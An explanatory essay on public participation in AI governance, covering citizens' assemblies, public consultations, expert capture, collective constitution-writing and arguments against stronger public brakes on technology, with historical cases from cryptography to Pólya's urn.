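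The evidence on AI in 2026 is mixed. The similar preferences in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* are encouraging, though agreement between countries can hide a split between parties within a country. The Future of Life Institute's statement has supporters on both the left and the right, but the American bill to ban superintelligence came from two politicians on the left, while President Trump wants to win the race to build it. If AI follows the path of climate change, voters could take sides later because leading politicians already have. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a campaigner with long experience of climate activism fears that AI is "almost inevitably" becoming a left-right issue. The campaigner looks for arguments that would interest right-wingers, but refuses to pretend to be a conservative.

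Advocates disagree about how to campaign for AI safety. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that anyone who wants treaties and controls on computing power is already in politics, but it asks campaigners to avoid "hobby politics", such as taking positions on immigration or the Middle East, because each position makes them less credible to people who might otherwise listen. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* would send activists to unions, churches and town halls, and to movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Unions and churches include voters from both parties. An alliance with No Kings would bring more supporters, but it would give Republicans a reason to see AI safety as their opponents' cause.

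### Who the experts work for

Experts can also mislead a government because of who employs them. Vermeer uses the history of encryption as a warning. Until the 1970s, the American military and its codebreakers in the National Security Agency (NSA) were almost the only people working in the field. Academics then invented public key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA feared it would no longer be able to read foreign communications. It tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, and warned an engineers' association that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules.

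The NSA began discussing the matter publicly only after the warning reached the press and Congress held hearings. In 1979 it joined talks with academics that produced an agreed system of review. Over the next two decades the government excluded businesses from its decisions, and the agreement broke down. Export controls cost American software firms sales and led engineers to build deliberately weak options into security standards. In 2023 researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to that practice. The NSA's staff understood codes very well, but their job was to break other people's, so they gave less weight to ordinary users' security.

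Many of the people who best understand frontier AI models work for the companies that sell them, so governments that rely on experts have difficulty getting independent advice. Even independent advice would not be neutral. Haas defines an epistemic community partly by its members' shared values, so a government that defers to one adopts those values along with its knowledge.

The NSA's change of approach also supports the view that insiders do better when outsiders are paying attention. Academics had good arguments before the hearings, but the agency had little reason to bargain. In Kazakhstan, where Nunn-Lugar later helped remove the Soviet weapons, a mass movement had already forced the main nuclear test site to close. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates may need a broader base to get what they want.

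Advisers' fear of losing access to officials is harder to test. The participants in the radical flank experiments were members of the public, not ministers deciding whose advice to take. Advisers can reduce the risk by keeping their organisations separate from the protesters', as long as officials notice the separation.

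## The case for citizens' assemblies and other structured deliberation

Supporters of structured deliberation argue that protests and expert briefings don't reveal what most people would choose if they had time to study an issue. Protesters are a self-selected group who care a great deal about it, and specialists have values and employers of their own. Pollsters reach a better cross-section of the public but, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls offer only broad indicators of how people may judge different proposals.

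Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, applies this argument to AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objects that society appears in their statement only as a beneficiary. Experts can estimate how many jobs an AI system will replace, but they have no special authority on how much unemployment a country should accept in return for cheaper services.

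### How an assembly works

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage.

The organisers needed 40 participants. Everyone at 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office received a letter with a questionnaire and an invitation. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available to give up four days.

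A plain draw among the 177 volunteers would have produced too many graduates, who made up 49% of that group but 44% of everyone who replied. The organisers therefore stratified the draw, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. The final panel consisted of 15 of the about 87 graduate volunteers and 25 of the about 90 others. Looking at education alone, a graduate had roughly a 17% chance of a seat and a non-graduate 28%.

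Stratification corrects only for traits the organisers measure. About one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some people off replying.

During the first weekend, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI centre, explained to the members how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs, and two Swiss members of parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. Between sessions, facilitators led small groups that had agreed rules on listening and sharing speaking time. The assembly members sorted their concerns into eight clusters, cut these to five on the third day, and spent the fourth drafting proposals, with the final wording on a large screen so that everyone could watch the edits. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a levy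 on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

In an exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at an average of 9.8 out of 11. They also reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start, although other research has found that people who understand AI better tend to be less receptive to it. One possible reason is that an AI research centre hosted the assembly and supplied its main lecturer. One of the assembly's proposals also asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the examples. This doesn't prove bias, but members cannot easily judge a programme's neutrality without knowing what it left out.

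Most designs end with an official response. The Swiss assembly's design did not include one because no public authority had commissioned the assembly. The organisers promised to publicise the proposals and explore how they might inform later debates.

### Denmark, Ireland and France

The main test of a citizens' assembly is what the authorities do with its recommendations, because good discussion is of limited use to the public if nobody acts on the result. Denmark built an early link between lay panels and lawmakers. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to advise it, ran "consensus conferences" with panels of around 15 lay people. Each panel spent two weekends studying a subject and choosing its own questions, then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report, which the Board sent to parliament.

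The first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament later excluded animal genetic engineering from a national biotechnology research programme, much as the panel had wanted. The arrangement still depended on political goodwill, and in 2011 the government withdrew the Board's state funding. The Board survived only by becoming a private foundation.

Ireland is the example advocates cite most. A citizens' assembly of 99 people and a judge spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Some 87% of those voting opposed keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee then worked through the recommendations, and in May 2018 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly and the public voted on different questions, but their similar majorities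 suggest that the assembly anticipated what the public would decide after a long debate.

The assembly's own effect is harder to judge. Campaigners had fought the ban for decades, and public anger had grown after Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 in an Irish hospital that had refused her an abortion. Ireland would probably have voted on the issue eventually. The assembly's most likely effect was to show nervous politicians that ordinary people, once informed, would accept a more liberal law than most parties had dared to propose.

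France's Citizens' Convention on Climate fared worse. In 2019 President Macron asked 150 people, again chosen by lottery, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels in a socially just way. He promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. They produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three at once, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and his government weakened or dropped many others before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. When the members met to grade the government's response, they gave it 3.3 out of 10.

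The Irish members had one main question, and Ireland already had a fixed procedure for changing its constitution. Parliament had also required the government to answer every recommendation and, if it accepted one, to say when it expected to hold any referendum. The French proposals affected dozens of industries and several ministries, each of which could lobby against the parts that affected it, and the proposals' only protection was the president's promise. An assembly on AI in general, like the Swiss one, would resemble the French case, while an assembly on whether the police may use facial recognition would be closer to the Irish one.

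### What governments and AI companies have tried

Taiwan reports the fastest uptake of any public deliberation on AI. In early 2024, criminals there were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos and images made with AI) in scam advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, organised an "alignment assembly". Tang says the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what the country should do, then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically. They met online in groups of ten, with AI used only to facilitate, and participants had to persuade the other nine in their group before their idea could go forward.

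According to Tang's account on archive.tw (2025), participants wanted advertisers to verify their identities and platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned advertisements. They also proposed slowing connections to any foreign platform that refused liability. The legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and another on fraud in July, and Tang says deepfake advertisements had almost disappeared by 2025.

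If this is right, Taiwan went from public discussion to law in four months. But the account comes from Tang, the minister who ran the exercise, and the details vary. In a version from the AI Now Institute, Tang says drafts appeared in May and everything passed in July. Before the assembly met, a 2023 law already required online investment advertisements to disclose who was behind them. The assembly may therefore have sped up and toughened a policy the government already favoured. The costs also fell heavily on foreign platforms, which have few voters in Taiwan. Tang says the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk and draws on the people harmed by each kind of system.

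AI companies have run exercises of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants used an online tool called Polis to submit statements and vote on one another's (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

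To stop a majority from deciding everything, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first divided participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

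If 90% of one group and 85% of the other supported a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. If 99% of one group but only half of the other supported it, it would score about 0.5, however large the first group was. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, race and religion. The result is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence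 about deliberation, because participants voted on ideas they mostly brought with them, without hearing evidence or talking to one another.

Anthropic took little from it. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports one new principle, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, and Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

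OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour that differed from their answers. Meta came closer to real deliberation. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in its virtual reality products in small online groups, and two later forums on AI chatbots each involved more than 1,000. Landemore wants Meta to turn these one-off pilots into a permanent institution.

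These exercises covered how a company's products should behave, but not whether or how fast the company should build a more powerful model, which are the decisions that worry the campaigners for a pause. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that a firm can leave contentious matters off the agenda and keep only the choices that disturb its business least. Even well-meaning researchers can narrow an agenda. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no way to do so, though whoever wrote it may have wanted Anthropic to build one.

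### Proposals for larger assemblies

Most of the newest plans still lack a sponsor with the power to carry them out. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly as one of 85 recommendations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that six months later the committee's vice-chair was still telling the government it must set one up. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* argues for a permanent assembly in Britain. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizen deliberation at the centre of international negotiations.

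In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that a global assembly could help to slow the race between AI companies and between countries. Like PauseAI's organisers, they think rivals keep racing because none trusts the others to stop. They compare this to the "stag hunt" in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them will leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, if he expects the others to leave. The United States and China would need inspections to trust each other, and a witness that both believe. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be that witness.

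The argument depends on governments preferring a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, just as players in a stag hunt prefer the stag they can only catch together to the hare each can catch alone. A leader as keen to win the race as President Trump may prefer the lead. An assembly could make it embarrassing for a government to reject a slowdown that the world's citizens had endorsed, but it would not give the government a military reason to accept one.

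Landemore would like a multi-year global process but doubts there is time for one. She proposes starting with a mass online consultation through AI companies' existing chatbots, followed by live online deliberation and then in-person assemblies. The chatbots would help draft a global constitution for AI. She acknowledges that the participants might be unrepresentative and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. Her opening stage also lacks selection by lottery, discussion between people and independence from AI companies, which are the main reasons to trust an assembly.

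*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a different answer to the problem of speed. An assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do during one, then judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This would leave urgent decisions to people who can make them quickly.

### Official consultations

Governments more often invite written comments from anyone. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI.

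| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models that anyone can download |
| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
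| What officials did with them | Linked concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group | Published the final plan six days after the deadline, without identifying any changes | Mentioned the consultation in a report without showing how it had affected the conclusions |

Aaronson and Moreno note that less than one percent of the population took part in each country. The actual shares were far lower, about one person in a million in the United States. Low participation is not necessarily a problem, since the Swiss assembly had only 40 members. But an open call mostly attracts people who already follow the subject, and a lottery brings in others who would never have volunteered a comment. The American agency asked 52 sub-questions, which some respondents found confusing. In Colombia, one respondent had trouble finding the draft.

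The study concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which published a detailed reply and created an advisory group that respondents had asked for. The American case shows how hard it is to measure influence from the outcome alone. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's report advised the government not to restrict them for now. The commenters got much of what they wanted, but the agency might have reached the same conclusion without their comments.

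### The legibility trap

Institutions keep asking for public input that changes little. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) blame the way agencies record that input. They call the problem the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify society into categories they can administer.

An agency can consult the public and still overlook the objections that would restrict it most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. This happens when the agency can account only for what it has written down, chooses the categories for its records before it meets anyone, and has no category for those objections. Suppose a city consults residents about police cameras and sorts their comments into privacy, accuracy and cost. A resident who says that the police should not have the cameras may be recorded under privacy. The city can then truthfully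 report that it heard 40 privacy concerns and has tightened its data policy, without having addressed whether the police should have the cameras.

Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from three American cases. In one, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county said that community engagement had been a priority and pointed to six meetings. But the participants named in its evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, and none of the documents records the participation of families whose data the algorithm uses. Officials discussed whether the tool would collect new data, but the documents show no discussion of whether poverty should count as a sign of risk.

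In 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council still extended the police department's contract for the technology. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, with an exception for "exigent circumstances" that the police define.

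Oakland, California, partly avoided the trap. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that helped: a power of refusal written into law in advance, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reports. Even so, a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents from the commission. Its nine members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

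The theory explains Allegheny better than Detroit. In Allegheny, nobody in authority seems to have considered the basic objection. Detroit's council members heard it in public and approved the contract anyway, and one of them argued that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this reduced a charge of racial injustice to a preference that the council could outweigh. A supporter of the contract could call the result an ordinary democratic defeat. The method may also miss objections that officials took seriously but didn't write down.

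### Challenge, or a duty to respond

If organisers control the agenda and the records, better discussion may not help much. Cohen and Suzor therefore want the public to be able to contest decisions about AI as well as contribute to them. Their article is mainly about private companies, and they argue that those in charge stay responsive when outsiders can challenge them. Outsiders would need to be able to organise, for example through collective bargaining or group legal action over data. They would also need independent information, such as audit results. Power within AI governance would have to be divided so that a company that makes the rules does not also judge every complaint about them.

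Contestation suits people who lose from a decision that the majority likes, since they can object without first persuading everyone else. It also works after a product is on sale, when people discover harms no assembly foresaw. But it favours people who can organise. A trade union can pay for a lawyer, while the families scored by Allegheny's algorithm may not know a score exists. Cohen and Suzor suggest that firms may have to pay some of the cost of taking part, which would make challengers partly dependent on the companies they challenge.

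Supporters of assemblies reply that a lottery reaches people who will never join a campaign or sue, and that the way to fix weak uptake is to bind the institution. Landemore asks governments to give assemblies official standing and public money, and to commit to acting on the results. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of this kind since 2019. Its parliament must debate each citizens' assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

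Most supporters of citizens' assemblies have good reason to ask governments to respond to recommendations rather than obey them. Voters can remove a minister who makes a bad decision, but not an assembly that was chosen by lottery and has already disbanded. Requiring a response makes recommendations harder to ignore and leaves elected politicians responsible. It can also become mere paperwork, with a ministry rejecting each proposal in a polite paragraph. The duty to respond therefore needs outside enforcement, for example by a court or a parliamentary committee that can call the minister back. This brings supporters of assemblies close to Cohen and Suzor's position.

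### How to recognise real influence

An official can consider a recommendation seriously and still reject it. Tokenism, to use Arnstein's term, is better understood as an exercise in which nothing the participants said could have changed the decision. To detect it, an observer has to know what the sponsor would have done without the assembly. The simplest way to make this known is for the sponsor to publish its intended decision before the assembly meets and explain every later change. Changes that require the sponsor to give up money or power are especially strong evidence of influence. Anthropic made a real change when it added a principle on disability, but it gave up little by doing so. A company that delayed a profitable model at an assembly's request would provide much stronger evidence.

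To test the claim that assemblies show what an informed public would decide, researchers could give two separately drawn panels the same question but different facilitators and expert witnesses. If both reached similar conclusions, the organisers' choices probably mattered little. If the panels disagreed, a government could get the answer it wanted by choosing who ran the assembly.

Pandey and Saxena write that their theory would be refuted if a well-designed exercise gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority to back it. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. Taiwan's anti-fraud laws are weak evidence against the theory, because the government that ran the assembly already wanted to act. Comparing the ministries' drafts from before March 2024 with the laws that passed would show which provisions, if any, came from the assembly's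 447 participants.

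## The case against stronger public brakes on technology

Campaigners, technical specialists and supporters of citizens' assemblies mostly want society to have more control over powerful technologies, but disagree about who should exercise it. Their opponents think people can already block or delay useful technologies too easily. Some argue that resistance is a form of inertia that protects what people have now but deprives others of future benefits. Others argue that restraint is pointless because useful technologies spread whatever anyone does. The strong forms of these two views are hard to reconcile, since resistance can do great harm only if it works.

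### Resistance as inertia

Harvard professor Calestous Juma studied nearly 600 years of opposition to new technologies in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He said in The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that people resist loss. He rejected the idea that they object because a technology is new or because they are ignorant. If he is right, the deficit model fails, because information will not reassure people who expect to lose their livelihoods.

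People rarely cite economic interests when they object to a new technology. Mechanical refrigeration threatened the trade in natural ice when it appeared in the 19th century, but the public argument was about whether refrigerated food was safe, as TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies* recounts. American dairy farmers fought margarine in the name of honest food, and a few states required sellers to dye it pink. Juma thought concerns about health, morals and the environment were often legitimate but also hid economic interests.

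Olson's theory of collective action helps to explain the pattern. An ice merchant knew roughly what refrigerators would cost him, but the families who would later use them to keep milk fresh for a week did not know they would benefit, and many had not been born. AI campaigners cite Olson on behalf of the present public, but future users are even harder to organise.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Opponents of refrigerators and margarine look foolish because those products turned out well, but early critics of asbestos and leaded petrol were right. Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Juma's view that much concern rests on perceived loss without firm evidence. During a dispute, however, evidence may be missing only because the harm has not appeared yet.

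Juma also stopped short of dismissing objectors. He found that tension rises when people expect a small group to take the benefits while everyone shares the risks. Campaigners raise a similar concern about frontier AI. Juma wanted governments to spread the gains more widely. The Belfer Center's *Innovation and Its Enemies* describes resistance as "not always futile".

### Permissionless innovation

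Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking officials first. He works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In its *Weekend Interview*, he calls the alternative, the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" approach and expects it to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality* that, for AI, his approach would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself.

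The law professor Gregory Dickinson defends the same default in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He says it means waiting to regulate until a technology has demonstrably done harm, not abandoning regulation. He also thinks rules made in advance protect large companies, which can afford to comply. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and its rival Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

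Waiting for harm before restricting a technology works best when the harm appears early, falls on a few people and can be put right. The drug thalidomide met none of these conditions. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of its safety. Doctors abroad were already prescribing it, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, very few of them American. Thierer's side can answer that the same power to withhold approval also delays good medicines, and that the patients who die waiting get little public attention. Regulators can err by allowing harmful products or by delaying useful ones, and a general presumption for or against permission cannot settle which error is worse for a particular technology.

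### Vetocracy

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the American system a "vetocracy", or rule by veto, in *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*. He says that since the 1960s the left and the right have both added constraints on government because they distrusted it. Companies, unions, homeowners and charities can now each stop projects they dislike. A federal agency that wants to change a rule, for example, must invite public comments. A major change can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and people who think the agency answered theirs inadequately can sue.

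Critics of tokenism complain that official consultations change little. Even so, a procedure that gives people almost no influence over the content of a decision can still let one of them delay it for years.

*How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (Rinehart, 2024) takes most of its examples from around San Francisco. A lawyer used California's environmental law to halt 20 affordable homes, arguing partly that the city had not studied their effect on the view from his house. A restaurant used a public review to stop a falafel shop opening nearby. Rinehart distinguishes such vetoes from regulations like building codes, which apply to everyone and can be judged on their merits. A veto lets a single neighbour or competitor stop one project. He accepts that projects affecting many people's quality of life deserve public input, and that listening to residents builds trust.

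AI companies now face the same problem when they build. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects worth billions of dollars, and describes these disputes as a proxy for wider worries about jobs and daily life. If so, a planning hearing is a poor place to settle those worries. But it may be residents' only chance to influence anything about AI, and they would still be worried without it.

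In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019) explains how procedures that look harmless individually can together stop an agency from acting. Each takes staff time, and a few busy managers must approve everything, so work queues up. One White House office, with about four dozen staff, has had to review between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election may replace the officials in charge. Courts then uphold about a third of challenges.

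Bagley discusses contrary evidence from Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, who counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies were still issuing many rules fairly quickly. He replies that most were routine, and that an agency afraid of lawsuits may write many weak rules instead of a few strong ones. His reply is plausible, but it means that counting rules cannot settle the question. Researchers would have to measure how strict the rules were and find out what agencies never attempted.

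Unlike Thierer, Bagley and Fukuyama want the state to do more. Bagley wants to free agencies from heavy procedure so that they can protect consumers, workers and the environment, and he thinks such procedure suits people who want less government. The reforms he and Fukuyama propose would speed up the work of an AI regulator as well as the building of data centres.

### Whether useful technologies always spread

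*The Coming Wave*, by Michael Bhaskar and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later led Microsoft AI, makes the best-known case that restraint fails. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that general-purpose technologies spread by default because they become cheaper and easier to use, countries compete for them, investors want returns and researchers share what they learn. They consider moratoriums unlikely, because no country or company will readily give up so much power alone, and add that societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable.

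This is only half of Suleyman's argument. He titles his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends it by insisting that containment must be possible, and he later proposes ten steps towards it. He fears uncontrolled AI and hopes that it will not follow the historical pattern.

The historical examples are weaker than they look. According to SuperSummary's study guide *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman cites the Ottoman Empire, which tried to ban the printing press but had an officially approved one in Istanbul some three centuries later. A ban that held for three centuries would have been remarkably effective at delaying the technology. There may also have been no ban. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes a historian who traces the belief largely to early European accounts and contrasts it with surviving Ottoman documents. If the sultans never banned printing,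 its slow arrival is not evidence of whether bans work. *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West* (Hippe, 2015) compares Europe, Korea and the Ottoman Empire and concludes that governments had a major impact on printing in both West and East.

Tokugawa Japan is another common example. From the 1630s its rulers kept out most Europeans, and with them many European inventions, until American steam warships forced the country to open in the 1850s. Historians now doubt Japan was ever so closed, since Dutch merchants kept trading at Nagasaki. Even so, the policy lasted more than 200 years. Its end supports a narrower claim than Suleyman's: a country that holds back alone may become vulnerable to rivals that do not.

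Even if a technology is certain to spread eventually, the date can matter a great deal. Suppose a new technology would save 100,000 lives a year, and a two-year delay would give engineers time to make a disaster that kills ten million people less likely. The delay would lead to 200,000 deaths that the technology could have prevented, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than two percentage points. People who disagree about delaying AI often disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. They also disagree about whether anyone would use the time well, or whether, as *Radical Optionality* warns, strict rules would drive development to places with less oversight. If development did move, the delay would do little to improve safety.

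Another reply is that AI is easier to restrain than most of the technologies in these histories. A craftsman could build a printing press or a knitting frame in a workshop. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe DNA-making machines that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. Frontier AI requires large data centres of specialised chips, which few companies can pay for. Brookings reports that lawmakers from both American parties worry about how much power those companies have. Because there are so few such companies, a government would also know whom to inspect.

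This advantage will probably not last. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, and once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. Restraint could delay the most capable models by some years, but it could not keep a particular ability scarce permanently. Such a delay is much less than a permanent ban, though it may be enough for someone who wants time to solve a safety problem.

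### The defence of slow lawmaking

Dickinson sees an advantage in a slow legislature. He thinks new media in particular, from the printing press to video games, have repeatedly produced wonder, then fear, then hasty laws. Lawmakers cannot know how people will use a technology, so a statute written for today's version soon fits badly. For example, the US Congress passed a law against computer hacking in 1986. As computers spread, its wording could have made criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer. Courts disagreed about its meaning for decades, until the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021.

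Dickinson would rely mainly on general rules that courts already apply, such as those on negligence, fraud and defamation. ChatGPT once generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that ordinary American libel law can deal with such cases. A company is liable if it designed its chatbot defectively, or if it learns of a false statement and keeps publishing it.

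Dickinson admits that some cases are harder, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and nobody can find the error in its software. Courts could leave the loss with the victim's insurer, presume that the manufacturer was careless, or hold it liable without proof of fault. He also mentions the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI's performance as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AIs doing the task.

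Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles, self-driving cars have one, and a new car passes if it crashes less often than the overall average. While humans drive 90% of the miles, that average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so a car with 1.5 crashes per million miles passes. Once self-driving cars cover 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1 and the same car fails. The standard would tighten as the technology improved, without new legislation.

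Courts can adapt in this way only after somebody has been hurt, and only if the victim can sue a defendant with enough money to pay. That works for libel and car crashes, but not for an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI that campaigners fear. Courts can also be slow, and took 35 years to settle the meaning of the hacking law.

In the United States, people who distrust hasty laws can also rely on the constitution, which Fukuyama wrote in *US debt* (2013) puts extraordinary obstacles in the way of strong political action. They did so after the November 2026 midterm elections. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) wrote that the elections were significant partly for their effect on existing policy debates. A week later, their colleague Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a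 Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. He saw this as a chance for a modest law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the results a success for supporters of regulation, but say it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress.

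Londono's reading depends on a veto. Someone who welcomes the president's veto over an AI law but condemns a neighbour's veto over a data centre must have a reason besides disliking vetoes. The usual libertarian reason is that a law compels everyone, while a new product affects only those who choose it. This is persuasive for a skee-ball arcade or a new phone, but much less so for a technology that can harm people who never agreed to use it.

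### Evidence that would count against the position

The claim that resistance is mostly inertia should be tested more fairly than by citing famous mistakes. Researchers could list technologies at the time people first objected to them, before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how often the objectors were right and estimate how much harm each kind of error did. The claim would be weaker if ignoring valid objections had done more harm than delaying useful technologies. Economists have estimated such harm for a few technologies, including GM crops and nuclear power, but these cases are disputed and too few to establish a general rate.

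Comparing similar places with different procedures is a useful way to test the vetocracy argument. The case for abolishing hearings would weaken if towns that abolished them built no faster, or built faster but made more expensive mistakes.

The claim that technological development is inevitable is the easiest to challenge, because one clear exception refutes its strongest form. Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later. Defenders of the claim can answer that few people want a human clone, so restraint has hardly been tested. A stronger counterexample would be a technology with great military or commercial value that several countries could have built but chose not to for decades.

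## Why institutions are slow to change

Researchers have several explanations for institutional inertia, and campaigners need to know which one applies. A march may help if politicians have not paid attention to a problem, but it does little to sway a president who intends to veto reform.

### Path dependence

Path dependence can keep a policy in place even when nobody is defending it. The usual illustration is an urn devised by the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one white, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After two reds, the chance of a third is 3/4. The chance that the first five draws are all red is therefore

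1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

Drawing five whites is equally likely, so the chance that the first five draws match is 1/3, compared with 1/16 for five coin tosses.

Early draws also matter far more than late ones. The first draw raises its colour's share of the urn from 1/2 to 2/3, while the hundredth can change it by only about one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what value, because every final proportion of red is equally likely.

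The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how technologies can compete in a similar way. Suppose half of all electricity companies prefer reactor design A by five points and the other half prefer design B by five points. Each reactor built makes its design one point more attractive to everyone, because engineers learn from it and suppliers start making the parts. If the companies choose in random order, one design will eventually lead by more than five reactors. From then on, even companies that preferred the other design will choose the leader. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that nuclear power developed much like this. The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines, and the experience gave that design a lead over rivals that may have been better for power stations.

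The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that in famous examples of lock-in, such as the QWERTY keyboard, there was little evidence that the losing design was better. They also pointed out that a company can make money by moving customers away from a clearly inferior product.

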